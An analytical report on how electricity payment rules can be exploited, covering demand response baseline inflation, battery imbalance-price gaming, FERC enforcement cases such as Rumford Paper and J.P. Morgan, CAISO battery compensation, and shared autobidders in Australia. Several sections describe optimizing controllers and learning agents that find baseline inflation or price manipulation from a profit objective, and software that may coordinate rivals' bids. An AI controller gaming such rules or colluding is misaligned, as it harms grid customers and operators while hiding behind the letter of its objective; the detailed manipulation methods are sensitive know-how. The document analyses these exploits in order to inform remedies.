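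But their simulated events fell on random days. Real events tend to fall on the hottest days, when air conditioners run hardest and an average of milder days is too low. Some programs therefore add a same-day adjustment. CAISO compares consumption in the couple of hours before the event with consumption at the same time on the ten earlier days, and scales the baseline by the ratio, by up to 20% in either direction. If the factory is using 11 MW before the event instead of its usual 10 MW, its baseline rises by 10%.

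A third method compares participants with a control group of similar users who do not take part in the event. If homes in the program average 1.5 kW during the event and matched homes average 2.0 kW, the reduction is 0.5 kW per home. Both groups have the same weather, so no adjustment for weather is necessary. The method works for houses but not for a paper mill, which has no close match.

Users can also declare a consumption schedule in advance and receive payment for staying below it. A declaration can account for events that an average would miss, such as a planned maintenance shutdown. But users can overstate their planned use unless the program checks the declaration.

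### What a higher baseline costs

The factory can raise its ten-day average by using 2 MW more in the same four hours of each of those ten days. The extra 80 MWh costs $3,200 at $40 per MWh. The baseline rises from 10 to 12 MW, and the payment for the event rises from $12,000 to $20,000, so the factory is $4,800 better off after paying for the extra electricity. The grid still gets a 3 MW cut, but it has to supply more electricity on ten other days.

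In general, raising consumption by the same amount on n baseline days pays off if

m · r > n · c

where r is the payment per MWh, c is the price of electricity and m is the number of events that use this baseline. Here a single event is enough, since 1,000 is more than 10 × 40. The same 2 MW costs even less under other rules, as the table shows for a factory that otherwise uses exactly 10 MW every day.

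| Baseline | What the factory does | Cost | Added payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten days | Uses 2 MW more on ten days | $3,200 | $8,000 |
| Highest five of ten days | Uses 2 MW more on five days | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Highest four of five days | Uses 2 MW more on four days | $1,280 | $8,000 |
| Ten-day average with same-day adjustment | Uses 2 MW more for two hours before the event | $160 | $8,000 |
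| Unchecked declaration | Declares 12 MW | $0 | $8,000 |

Same-day adjustment improves accuracy on hot days, but it is easy to exploit. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) analyzes CAISO's version and concludes that each user would raise its consumption before the event by the full 20% that the cap allows. The user needs to know that an event is coming, and programs usually give notice so that people can prepare. Some of that preparation produces the same meter readings as gaming the baseline. For example, a building that cools its rooms early so that it can switch off the air conditioning during the event also raises its baseline.

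With a plain ten-day average, the factory doesn't need to know when the event will be. It can use 2 MW more on every ordinary day, which costs $320 a day, and earn an extra $8,000 from each event. This is profitable if there is more than one event for every 25 ordinary days.

### How a controller could find this

Suppose a controller's objective is to maximize demand response payments minus the cost of electricity. Its consumption today affects the baseline for later events, so the objective rewards it for using more electricity on ordinary days, even though its instructions don't mention raising the baseline.

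Whether the controller uses more electricity to raise its baseline depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the baseline is the ten-day average and each day has a 5% chance of an event. Using one more MWh in the measured hours today costs $40 and raises the baseline by 0.1 MWh until ten more ordinary days have passed, so each event in that time pays $100 more. If the controller counts only tomorrow's payments, the expected gain is $5 and the extra consumption loses money. Over eight days the expected gain is $40, which equals the cost. Over nine days it is $45, so the best plan is to use more. In reinforcement learning, the discount on future rewards has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the later payments are worth about $30 today and the controller should not use more, but at 0.99 they are worth about $50 and it should.

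An optimizer needs to know the baseline rule, whether today is an event day, how likely events are on later days, and what the site consumed on the days that count toward the baseline. A learning agent can infer the rule from its payments. It doesn't need to observe past consumption, since the policy "use more on every ordinary day" depends only on whether today is an event day. But it does need training runs that last for weeks. If each run ends at midnight, as the objective does in Mylonas and colleagues' design, the agent never receives the later payment and has no reason to inflate the baseline. With same-day adjustment, however, a plan covering a single afternoon is long enough to inflate it.

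Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines*, showed this with a conventional optimizer that scheduled the battery of a simulated home in Honolulu with solar panels. It minimized the cost of electricity minus payments for exported power and demand response. Its inputs each day included whether an event would occur that day, but only the probability of an event on later days. It planned over a horizon such as 30 days, carried out the first day of the plan, and then planned again. Over 66% of the average apparent reduction during events could come from higher consumption on other days.

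A battery lets a household inflate its baseline at little cost because the household can use the extra electricity later. If the battery charges at 6 pm instead of noon, for example, the meter records more consumption in the measured hours. Ellman and Xiao note that manipulating a baseline once took effort or discomfort, such as changing the air conditioning by hand. With an automated battery, customers may do it without knowing. The 66% figure comes from one simulated home in one program, so it isn't an estimate for demand response in general.

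Wang and Tang prove more generally that when a baseline averages recent days, a user who maximizes its own payoff consumes at least its normal amount on ordinary days and at most its normal amount on event days. In their simulated household, which paid $0.12 per kWh for electricity, inflation grew as the rebate rose from $0.06 to $0.18 per kWh. At $0.06, with all seven days counting, it almost disappeared. They also found that a user cuts consumption only if its baseline is above a certain threshold, so the program can lose a real reduction if the baseline is too low.

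Both studies gave the software the baseline formula and used conventional optimization. No published simulation seems to show a reinforcement learning agent inflating its own baseline, so it is unknown how readily ordinary training would lead to this. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* assumes that users don't manipulate their baselines because events are hard to forecast. That argument is weak for software, since Ellman and Xiao's optimizer inflated the baseline when given only the probability of an event, though it may be reasonable for households acting by themselves.

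### Cases of inflated baselines

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, has pursued several companies for inflating baselines in schemes devised by people rather than software.

Two paper mills in Maine used the same method in 2007. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid large users who offered to cut their demand the next day. It set each user's first baseline from the user's average grid consumption between 7 am and 6 pm over five business days. After that the baseline was a rolling average, but it excluded every day when the operator accepted the user's offer. A user whose offers always succeeded could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per MWh, and market prices were almost always higher, so offers at $50 nearly always succeeded.

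According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford Paper's mill used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it on site. During the five baseline days, managers told the operators to turn the generator down in the measured hours, so the mill drew 30–45 MW from the grid until 6 pm and 5–10 MW afterwards. Rumford expected the replacement electricity to cost $120,000 and planned to recover this within a week. It then ran the generator as before and offered a reduction on almost every working day until February 2008, without ever cutting its consumption.

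ISO New England paid $3.34 million for these reductions, of which Rumford received $2.84 million. The consultancy Competitive Energy Services, which had proposed the plan, received about $167,000. Rumford's senior managers had repeatedly asked the consultancy whether the plan was legitimate, and it assured them it was. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return its $2.84 million and pay a $10 million penalty, but it was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3.04 million for both.

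According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale, turning down a generator by 3 MW for the five baseline days at a cost of about $10,000. ISO New England paid $5,015 for the first day of supposed reductions and $445,901 in total. Lincoln's share was $379,016, about 38 times what it spent. Lincoln denied that it had intentionally created a misleading baseline. FERC ordered it to return the money and pay a $5 million penalty, but the company went into liquidation. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records a settlement that gave FERC claims on Lincoln's remaining assets, which were unlikely to cover the full amount.

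A change to the program's rules ended the scheme much sooner. In February 2008, ISO New England raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh, so that offers would be accepted less often and baselines would update. The ISO accepted Lincoln's last offer on 7 February, four days before the minimum reached $121, and Rumford stopped making offers at about the same time.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) records penalties of $7.5 million for Competitive Energy Services and $1.25 million for its managing partner, Richard Silkman. Their spokesman told the Portland Press Herald that they had not had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses. The company and Silkman settled in November 2020. According to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020*, the company's penalty fell to $708,159 and Silkman's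 to $600,000, and the company also returned $166,841.

A controller that set the generator's output and made the daily offers could arrive at the mills' scheme by maximizing payments minus energy costs. Planning eight working days ahead would be enough to find a profit, because at the first day's rate, Lincoln's 85% share would have covered its $10,000 in three days. FERC's rule against manipulation requires intent, which is harder to prove when software makes the choice.

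In the Baltimore case, the aggregator Enerwise had enrolled the Camden Yards baseball stadium in a PJM program for grid emergencies and measured the stadium's reductions against its same-day consumption in the hours around each event. Stadium staff testified that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to turn on everything they could before events. That August, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment before a test, then powered them down 15 minutes before it began. They also raised consumption before three real emergencies in 2010, which added to demand just as the grid was running short.

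On 24 September 2010, witnesses noticed that the stadium's lights were on although there was no game. PJM then refused to use the same-day method for the 2010 events. Under another method the stadium still met its commitment of 4.3 MW, and the extra consumption earned nothing. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise imposed a $780,000 penalty and required it to invest $500,000 in metering and automatic controls. Enerwise also returned $20,726 in profit from a backup generator that the stadium could not run reliably alongside its other one. It neither admitted nor denied manipulation. Charging a battery before each event would have had the same effect on the meter without being visible to witnesses.

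Evidence about households is thinner. *Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) reports a randomized trial in Anaheim, California. Wang and Tang cite it to support their claim that manipulation is a key reason rebate programs are inefficient, but they do not give the size of the effect. A randomized trial is well suited to finding manipulation because households outside the program have no reason to use more electricity on ordinary days. If participants use more than those households on ordinary days, the difference is evidence of baseline inflation.

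### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedies adjust the formula. Counting all recent days, rather than only the highest, makes inflating the baseline more expensive. A lower rebate makes it less profitable but also buys fewer real reductions. A same-day adjustment can use the hours before the program sends the notice, although these are a poorer guide to the afternoon's weather. Baselines can be inaccurate even without manipulation. Todd, Cappers and colleagues, in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, report that weather-adjusted averages of the highest days perform best among current baseline methods for homes but are still biased.

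A control group removes most of a participant's incentive to inflate its consumption before an event, because its own past consumption no longer affects its payment. The measurement is more accurate when the groups are larger. If evening consumption varies between homes with a standard deviation of 1 kW, a measured reduction of 0.5 kW has a standard error of 0.14 kW with 100 homes in each group and 0.014 kW with 10,000 in each. However, the control homes can't help during the event.

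The controller must also be unable to change consumption in the control homes. Suppose an aggregator runs 1,000 homes in an event and 100 control homes. If it charges cars in the control homes so that each uses 1 kWh more, the measured reduction rises by 1 kWh in every participating home. The aggregator buys an extra 100 kWh and is paid for an extra 1,000 kWh of reduction. Measuring only a sample of homes creates a similar weakness. Some homes have meters that don't record use hourly or more often. FERC (2026) describes how PJM replaced a fixed estimate of these homes' savings with measurements from a representative sample of homes whose meters do, which PJM considered more accurate. But if a controller can tell which homes are in the sample, it can earn the full payment by cutting consumption only there.

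Other proposals ask users to declare their own baselines and make false declarations expensive. Ellman and Xiao summarize several in which the program leaves some users out of each event, and those users must consume what they declared or pay a penalty. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* describes a mechanism that combines declarations with random calls and makes telling the truth each user's best strategy, whatever the others declare.

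How often the program calls each user matters a great deal. Suppose the factory declares 12 MW instead of 10 MW. If the program calls it, it gains $8,000. If not, it can avoid the penalty by actually using 12 MW for four hours, which costs $320. With q for the probability of a call, lying loses money only if

q · 8,000 < (1 − q) · 320

or q is below about 3.8%. The program would have to enroll more than 26 such factories for each one it calls. If it pays $100 per MWh instead of $1,000, it can call each factory in up to 28% of events, but fewer factories will interrupt production for that price.

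Declarations also burden honest users. A factory with a production plan can predict its consumption fairly well, but a family that unexpectedly cooks for guests would pay a penalty for its inaccurate declaration. Wang and Tang warn that the reporting itself may discourage customers from taking part. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) keeps the declaration but uses a simpler scheme that selects certain consumers for each event.

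Without waiting for the program to change, aggregators can remove the controller's incentive to use more on ordinary days. They can treat the baseline as a fixed number in the controller's plan, or train a learning agent on payments calculated from consumption before the agent took over. For the factory, this means giving up the $4,800, so an aggregator that does it will earn less than a competitor that doesn't, unless the program closes the loophole for everyone.

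## Bidding a battery under rules that can be exploited

Demand response programs pay users for cutting consumption below a baseline that the users can raise. In a wholesale market, a battery can move the price its owner is paid, and the owner sometimes earns more when the battery moves that price in the wrong direction.

### Relieving a shortage and causing one

Ordinary arbitrage helps the grid. The battery charges when power is plentiful and discharges when it is scarce, which raises the low price a little and lowers the high one. Both effects reduce the owner's profit, which comes from the gap between the two prices. A battery that exploits a settlement rule instead briefly worsens a shortage, which raises the price, and the owner collects the higher price on everything else it supplies in that period. A rough test for this kind of exploitation is whether the owner would earn less if the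 battery's actions had no effect on the price. The earlier battery that discharges at 50 MW instead of 100 MW to protect its price withholds help without adding to the shortage, and by this test it is not exploiting a settlement rule.

The rules can be exploited when one price covers a period much longer than the battery needs to switch between charging and discharging. Suppose the grid is short by 40 MW for fourteen minutes of a quarter-hour and by 45 MW for the other minute. The grid operator has 50 MW of reserve at €100 per MWh and more at €500. A 10 MW battery that discharges for the whole quarter-hour supplies 2.5 MWh at €100 and earns €250.

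If the battery charges during the worst minute, the shortage in that minute grows to 55 MW, so the operator needs 5 MW of the expensive reserve. The battery supplies only 2.17 MWh over the quarter-hour, but it earns €1,083 if the most expensive reserve sets the price for the whole period. If the price is instead the average cost of the reserves, weighted by how much of each the operator used, it rises only to €104 per MWh. The battery then earns €226, less than if it had helped throughout. With average pricing, charging in the worst minute earns more than helping throughout in this example only if the most expensive reserve costs more than about €1,560 per MWh.

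### Gaming the Belgian and Dutch imbalance price

*Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works under the price rules of two countries. Both countries settle imbalances every quarter-hour but calculate the price differently.

| | Belgium (Elia) | Netherlands (TenneT) |
|---|---|---|
| Price level | Volume-weighted average of the reserves used | Most extreme price among the reserves used |
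| Direction | Whether the system as a whole was short or in surplus | Whether the operator used upward reserves, downward reserves or both |
| Prices per quarter-hour | One for everybody | Usually one, but two if the operator used both kinds of reserve with no steady trend |

When the Dutch rule produces two prices, companies that are short pay the higher one and companies with a surplus receive the lower one. This penalizes a battery that pushes the grid from surplus into shortage.

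The study used a conventional optimizer with no learning. It controlled a 10 MW / 20 MWh battery minute by minute, using 2023 data. The energy E that the battery had to deliver or absorb over the quarter-hour was fixed in advance, so the optimizer solved

maximize λ · E subject to Σ (dₜ − cₜ) · Δt = E

where λ is the imbalance price. A second optimization inside the first represented the grid operator, which calls on the cheapest reserves that cover the imbalance left after the battery has acted. Because E was fixed, the optimizer could earn more only by changing the price. Karimi Madahi and colleagues compared each result with a battery that delivered the same energy at constant power.

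On the evening of 25 March 2023, Belgium had a small power surplus and a negative price, so batteries earned money by charging. The optimized battery charged in every minute except the seventh, when it discharged at full power. Elia was already using more downward reserve in that minute than in any other, and the extra power forced it to use more extreme bids. The price fell from −€85 to −€351 per MWh. Karimi Madahi and colleagues put the gain at €692.9, but that figure multiplies the price change by the battery's average power of 2.6 MW. Over a quarter-hour, 2.6 MW is 0.65 MWh, so the gain should be about €173. Averaging the price across minutes gave little protection, probably because the battery absorbed most of the surplus in the other minutes, which left the seventh with most of the weight in the average.

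In another Belgian quarter-hour, charging steadily at 8.9 MW turned a 4.4 MW surplus into a shortage and lost €305. The optimizer instead discharged the battery in the first minute, which triggered a manual reserve that stayed active until the end of the quarter-hour. According to the study, the battery could then charge the same total energy without reversing the imbalance, and it made €195.

In one of the two Dutch cases, the optimized battery both helped and harmed the grid. A battery charging steadily at 5.7 MW pushed the grid into shortage at several moments and triggered the two-price rule, so it paid €133.5 per MWh. The optimized battery helped by staying idle when the grid was nearly balanced, but it also discharged in the sixth minute to increase the surplus and make the price more negative. Together, these two changes were worth €550.

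The other Dutch case is harder to blame on the battery. Shortly after midnight on 17 January 2023, TenneT's net use of reserves rose steadily through a quarter-hour, which the rule treats as a shortage. The battery, discharging at an average of 9 MW, therefore received the shortage price even though it worsened the imbalance in nearly every minute. It also charged in the fourteenth minute to push the price up further.

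The study's examples are a few selected quarter-hours out of about 35,000 in a year, and the optimizer had the data for each full quarter-hour in advance. A real controller would have to predict which minute will set the price, and would lose money if it predicted wrong. The objective also ignores battery wear and the energy lost in the extra swings. The study proves that the opportunity exists, but doesn't measure how often it arises or what it would earn over a year, and doesn't report anyone using it.

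*Balancing Markets* (Vermeulen, 2025), a Delft master's thesis supervised by one of the study's co-authors, modeled the same two markets. It found that pricing at the most extreme reserve leaves more room for gaming than averaging, although averaging doesn't rule out extreme prices either. Using two prices does more than a single price to discourage batteries from overreacting, but can cause large losses for companies that misjudge the imbalance. The thesis also found that a battery has little power over the price when the imbalance is small. This seems to conflict with the Belgian cases, where the surplus averaged only a few megawatts. The thesis models many batteries as one, which may explain some of the difference.

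Both works suggest settling every five minutes instead of fifteen. If a 10 MW battery charges for 14 minutes of a quarter-hour and discharges for one, both at full power, it ends up with 13% less energy than if it had charged throughout. With one minute of discharging in a five-minute period, the loss is 40%. Shorter periods therefore make gaming more expensive but don't rule it out. Karimi Madahi and colleagues also propose adjusting each company's settled position for the number of minutes in which it helped the grid. Vermeulen suggests looser entry requirements for the reserve market, so that more batteries sell their help to the grid operator directly.

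### J.P. Morgan's power plants

People have exploited compensation rules without using an optimizer. Between September 2010 and November 2012, staff at J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy, a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, used twelve bidding strategies to draw payments from the grid operators in California (CAISO) and the Midwest (MISO). The subsidiary controlled several gas plants in Southern California that cost more to run than the usual market price of $30–35 per MWh.

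Both grid operators compensate a plant if market revenue doesn't cover its bid. For example, a plant that bid $50 per MWh and runs when the price is $30 receives another $20. Without this guarantee, owners of gas plants would add a margin to their bids in case they couldn't recover the cost of starting up.

FERC's settlement order of July 2013 explains how the first strategy worked. CAISO let each plant charge up to twice its estimated cost for its minimum output, the lowest level at which the plant can run reliably. The company asked about $90 per MWh for this output, which cost about $45 per MWh to produce. It bid −$30 per MWh for all output above the minimum, which meant it would pay CAISO to take the power. A hypothetical plant with 100 MW of minimum output and 200 MW above it would have an average bid of $10 per MWh. Because these averages were low, CAISO's software scheduled such plants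 for the next day.

On the day, the company bid slightly above the market price, so CAISO often turned the plants down to their minimum. The plants then didn't produce the cheap power that had got them scheduled, and CAISO paid the full $90 for the expensive part. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to fuel and operate. CAISO then paid $159,987 in compensation, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, two units that had rarely run before made $27 million this way. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5–2 billion through 2018 if the strategy worked for all the California plants.

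Other strategies relied on physical limits that tie a plant's output in one hour to its output in the next. CAISO scheduled one day at a time, and its software allowed for the time a plant needs to ramp down. The company bid −$30 per MWh for the last hours of one day, was scheduled for a large output, and then asked $999 for the first two hours of the next. CAISO had to pay $999 for the ramp-down when power was worth about $12. In Michigan, the company waited until a plant had been scheduled for the last four hours of a Sunday, then raised the plant's minimum running time from four hours to twenty and raised most of its offer prices for Monday to $1,000. The company would have received about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to generate, but a MISO operator noticed and overrode the software.

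The staff worked by trial and error, somewhat as a learning algorithm would, though none was involved. They tried a pattern of bids, read the daily reports on what the software had accepted and paid, and learned to predict its response. Some trials failed. Alternating high and low bids in the Midwest for one day lost $139,000 because MISO's system blocked the compensation.

The company paid a $285 million penalty and returned $125 million, of which $124 million went to California. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

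### Compensation for batteries in California

CAISO later extended the same compensation, which it calls bid cost recovery, to batteries. Batteries have no start-up costs, so the original reason for the payment mostly doesn't apply to them. But their state of charge ties their operation in one hour to their operation in others, even more tightly than ramping does for a gas plant.

CAISO's *Storage Bid Cost Recovery and Default Energy Bid Enhancements* (2024) describes how a battery could profit from this. If it was too empty to deliver energy it had sold the day before, it had to buy that energy back at the real-time price. CAISO then calculated the shortfall for that hour as

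energy bought back × (real-time price − battery's real-time bid)

The payment grows as the battery's bid falls. Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh and has sold all of it for delivery at 19:00 at $80 per MWh. At 17:00 it offers the same energy at the current price of $60, and CAISO's software accepts. At 19:00 the battery is empty and bids −$100, so it has to buy back the 100 MWh at the current price of $200, which costs $20,000. The battery receives 100 × (200 + 100), or $30,000, under the old formula.

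| | Keeps its charge | Sells early, no compensation | Sells early, old formula | Sells early, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead sale | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Early sale | – | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Buy-back | – | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Compensation | – | – | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | −$6,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 |

The battery triples its income by being empty when the grid needs it most. The reverse also works, where a battery is committed to charging but is already full.

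An autobidder would find this strategy only if its objective included the compensation. A battery can also end up empty without strategic bidding. The real-time software looks only about an hour ahead, so at 17:00 it may discharge a battery without accounting for its 19:00 sale. Batteries received about $58 million in compensation between January 2022 and September 2024, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025). That was about 8% of all such payments, while batteries supplied 1.7% of the energy. CAISO's total doesn't separate payments that resulted from strategic bidding from those that didn't.

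In a 2024 order, FERC penalized Vista over its promises to absorb surplus power with a 40 MW / 40 MWh battery, which needed enough room to take that power in. On 33 days in the summer of 2022, the company forecast that the battery would be almost empty at midnight, although it knew or should have known that another promise would keep the battery about half full until then. CAISO accepted the offer to absorb 40 MW, found too little room, and often had to discharge the battery to make some, paying for that energy at the battery's own bid price. Vista received about $1.49 million in compensation and $185,000 for the promises themselves. It returned both sums and paid a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation. The settlement required training for its trading personnel, which suggests that people chose or at least approved the forecasts. RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of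 Market Monitoring (DMM)* lists similar fines on Sonoran West Solar Holdings.

CAISO has revised the rules twice. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2022) approved the first change, which ended compensation in periods when a reserve promise forces a battery to charge or discharge. The second took effect on 1 December 2024 and limits the influence of the battery's bid. When a battery buys energy back, CAISO now uses the lowest of the day-ahead price, the real-time price and its own estimate of the battery's costs, unless the battery's bid is higher than that figure, in which case it uses the bid. If CAISO's estimate is $90 in the example above, the lowest figure is the day-ahead price of $80, and the compensation falls to $12,000. In three hypothetical cases that CAISO designed to show excessive payments, the new formula cut the total from $151,409 to $25,352.

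CAISO's market monitor, a department that watches for abuse, told FERC that this would reduce gaming without ending it. The new formula still refunds the loss on the buy-back, so the owner doesn't face the real-time price for failing to deliver. In the example, selling early at $60 is no longer worthwhile. But if the price at 17:00 were $90, selling early would earn $9,000 instead of $8,000, even though the energy would be worth $200 to the grid two hours later.

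The monitor wants to go further. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Updated Discussion and Issue Paper* (2026) recommends that batteries receive no compensation by default, with a few exceptions. One exception would cover cases where CAISO lowers a battery's bid to prevent abuse of market power and thereby causes the battery to discharge too soon. CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), published in July, puts other work first, including better estimates of batteries' costs, and plans a draft final proposal covering compensation by the end of 2026. A month earlier, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Working Group Presentation* (2026) had objected to this order of work.

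### Fix the rule, restrict the controller or accept the cost

Of these options, only fixing the rule binds every battery, but it can also take money from owners who did nothing wrong. The California Community Choice Association, which represents local electricity buyers, asked in comments published by CAISO (2025) for a rule based on who caused the loss instead of a blanket end to day-ahead compensation. That is fairer in principle, but someone would have to determine whether a low bid at 17:00 was a strategy or a bad forecast.

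An owner can act sooner by restricting its own controller. In California, the owner can leave compensation out of the controller's objective. The early sale in the example then counts as a $6,000 loss, so the controller keeps the battery's charge. The controller would still sell if a real emergency pushed the 17:00 price to $1,000. A hard limit that always reserves energy for later sales would be worse because it would block the emergency sale too.

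Leaving out the payment doesn't work for the imbalance price, because that price also rewards helping the grid. If the controller ignores its effect on the price, it has no incentive to make a shortage worse, but it may charge so hard that it turns a surplus into a shortage, as the steady battery did in Belgium. A designer could instead have the controller estimate the price with and without its actions, and use whichever price is worse for the owner. In the opening example, the battery that charges in the worst minute would then credit itself with €100 per MWh instead of €500, and would do better by discharging throughout. The owner gives up some revenue, and the estimate could be wrong.

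Banning particular tricks is less reliable. J.P. Morgan's staff found twelve, so banning one would have left eleven others. In its order on the case, FERC repeated its earlier view that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", which is why its rule against manipulation is broad.

The remaining option is to tolerate the loss. The trade group American Clean Power – California argued for a version of this in CAISO's *Comments on December 4 meeting and the Updated Discussion & Issue Paper*, saying that changes to day-ahead compensation would have limited impact and should wait. Batteries received about $18 million in real-time compensation in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* (2025), and proving systematic gaming is expensive. Tolerating a small loss is reasonable if it stays small,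 but battery capacity in CAISO's own area grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 16,531 MW in June 2026. The $18 million also doesn't account for the risk of batteries being empty at the evening peak.

### Whether exploitation is the rule-maker's problem

Some would say that a battery owner has no duty to guess what a rule was for. The grid operator wrote the formula, the owner followed it, and the operator can learn from the resulting profit what to fix. This argument has some merit. Karimi Madahi and colleagues found flaws by letting an optimizer search for them, and the Dutch rule that pays a battery for worsening an imbalance needs fixing whoever profits from it.

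Fixing the rules is slow, however. CAISO held its first workshop on battery compensation on 8 July 2024, and the new formula applied from 1 December. California's real-time market sets prices every five minutes, so software had about 42,000 chances to exploit the old formula between those dates. The new formula didn't enter the live settlement system until 17 September 2025, according to CAISO (2025). Even quick fixes may not be enough against a bidder who keeps looking for new exploits. CAISO and MISO made four emergency rule changes in response to J.P. Morgan's bids, each effective from the day they requested it. The company began ten of its twelve strategies while FERC was already investigating.

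Exploitation also reveals a flaw only if someone recognizes it, and whoever is profiting has a reason to keep quiet. When CAISO's market monitor called in the spring of 2011 to ask about the strange bids, J.P. Morgan's staff said they wanted CAISO to select the plants and to respond to real-time prices, but didn't mention the compensation.

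## Keeping competing batteries' bidding software independent

J.P. Morgan's staff exploited payment rules, but a battery owner can also raise the price by selling less, as in the earlier example of a battery that discharges at 50 MW instead of 100 MW. Rivals normally limit this because they can sell the energy that the owner holds back. Suppose two owners each have such a battery. As before, the price is €120 per MWh minus €1 for every megawatt discharged, and stored energy costs €20 per MWh.

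| | A's output | B's output | Price per MWh | A's profit per hour | B's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes its own profit | 33.3 MW | 33.3 MW | €53 | €1,111 | €1,111 |
| Both maximize their joint profit | 25 MW | 25 MW | €70 | €1,250 | €1,250 |
| A breaks away from the joint plan | 37.5 MW | 25 MW | €57.50 | €1,406 | €938 |

In the first row, neither owner can gain by changing its output alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the competitive level for these two owners. Both would earn more at 25 MW, but each could then gain by selling more. That incentive keeps the price down.

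An agreement between competing owners to stay at 25 MW would generally be illegal, but bidding software can produce similar prices without any owner asking for them. Rivals may use the same provider's autobidder, which may in effect protect all its customers' profits. Separate learning agents may also settle into high bids by trial and error.

### Two autobidders in Australia

The market operator AEMO publishes every bid in Australia's National Electricity Market, but its registration data don't record whose software generated each bid. Eschenbaum used company filings, owners' statements and the make of the equipment to link 42 of 52 batteries to 11 software providers for April 2025 to February 2026. Two commercial autobidders, Tesla Autobidder (2.32 GW) and Fluence Mosaic (2.19 GW), ran about two-thirds of these batteries' 6.64 GW.

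Each region has its own price, so regional shares matter more. Of the capacity with a known provider, Tesla had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria, and Fluence had 63% in New South Wales. In South Australia the largest share was 29%. Half of the 14 links to Tesla are only "probable", mostly because Eschenbaum inferred the software from the hardware. An owner that bought Tesla batteries but bids with other software would therefore be in the wrong group. Such mistakes are more likely to hide a difference between providers than to create one.

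### Bids that move together

Batteries that use the same software can bid alike even if the software bids for each owner separately. If the provider forecasts tight supply in the evening, stored energy becomes more valuable for every customer, and the software raises all their offers. Similar bids are therefore not evidence of weak competition.

A disclosure reform on 1 July 2025 strengthened this effect. AEMO began to publish how full each region's batteries had been in the latest five-minute interval, and how much energy each battery had held on the previous trading day. Traders previously had to infer this from prices and output. Eschenbaum calculated how closely pairs of batteries moved together within each day, where 1 means perfectly in step and 0 means no relationship:

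| Pair of batteries | Level of bids, before | Level of bids, after | Timing of rebids, before | Timing of rebids, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

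The change is clearest in the timing of rebids, which became more synchronized between batteries with the same provider but not between other pairs. The evidence from bid levels is weaker because synchronization increased only in relative terms. It was unchanged for pairs that shared both a provider and a region, and fell for all other pairs.

The reform also seems to have improved arbitrage. Eschenbaum checked whether small changes to a battery's energy bids would have raised its owner's profit. Before the reform, at least one change would have gained more than A$1 in 21.7% of the sampled cases, compared with 8.8% afterwards. For gains above A$100, the share fell from 13.0% to 0.9%. Batteries also raised their highest offers more when the region's storage was low. However, the period before the reform was only three months of autumn and early winter, so the season or the growing fleet may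 explain some of the improvement. This is less of a problem for the comparison between types of pairs, which covers the same months for every type.

Synchronized bids can cost customers money even if every bid serves only the battery's owner. Suppose demand is 10,000 MW in a tight hour and 8,000 MW in an easy one. With many software providers, whose forecast errors partly cancel out, the price is A$120 per MWh in the tight hour and A$80 in the easy one, and customers pay A$1.84 million in total. If one provider's forecast drives most bids, the prices might be A$130 and A$70. The average price is still A$100, but customers pay A$1.86 million because they use more in the expensive hour.

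### Testing whose profit the bids serve

Eschenbaum then tested whether the bids served only the battery's owner. He took auctions between 16:00 and 22:00 in which a battery had offered capacity just above the market price. He moved 10%, 25% or 50% of this capacity down to the price band where the auction had cleared, left all other bids unchanged, and reran the auction with an open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch software. With the original bids, this copy came within A$0.05 per MWh of the published price in half of the tested auctions and within A$20 in 97%.

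Each rerun shows how much the owner would have gained, after subtracting the value of the energy it could no longer sell later. It also shows how much rival batteries with the same provider would have lost from the lower price. If the owner would have gained, a bidder serving only that owner should have made the change. The conduct parameter λ measures how much weight the bidder seems to give to the rivals. A bidder with weight λ leaves the bid alone if

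owner's gain − λ · same-provider rivals' loss ≤ 0

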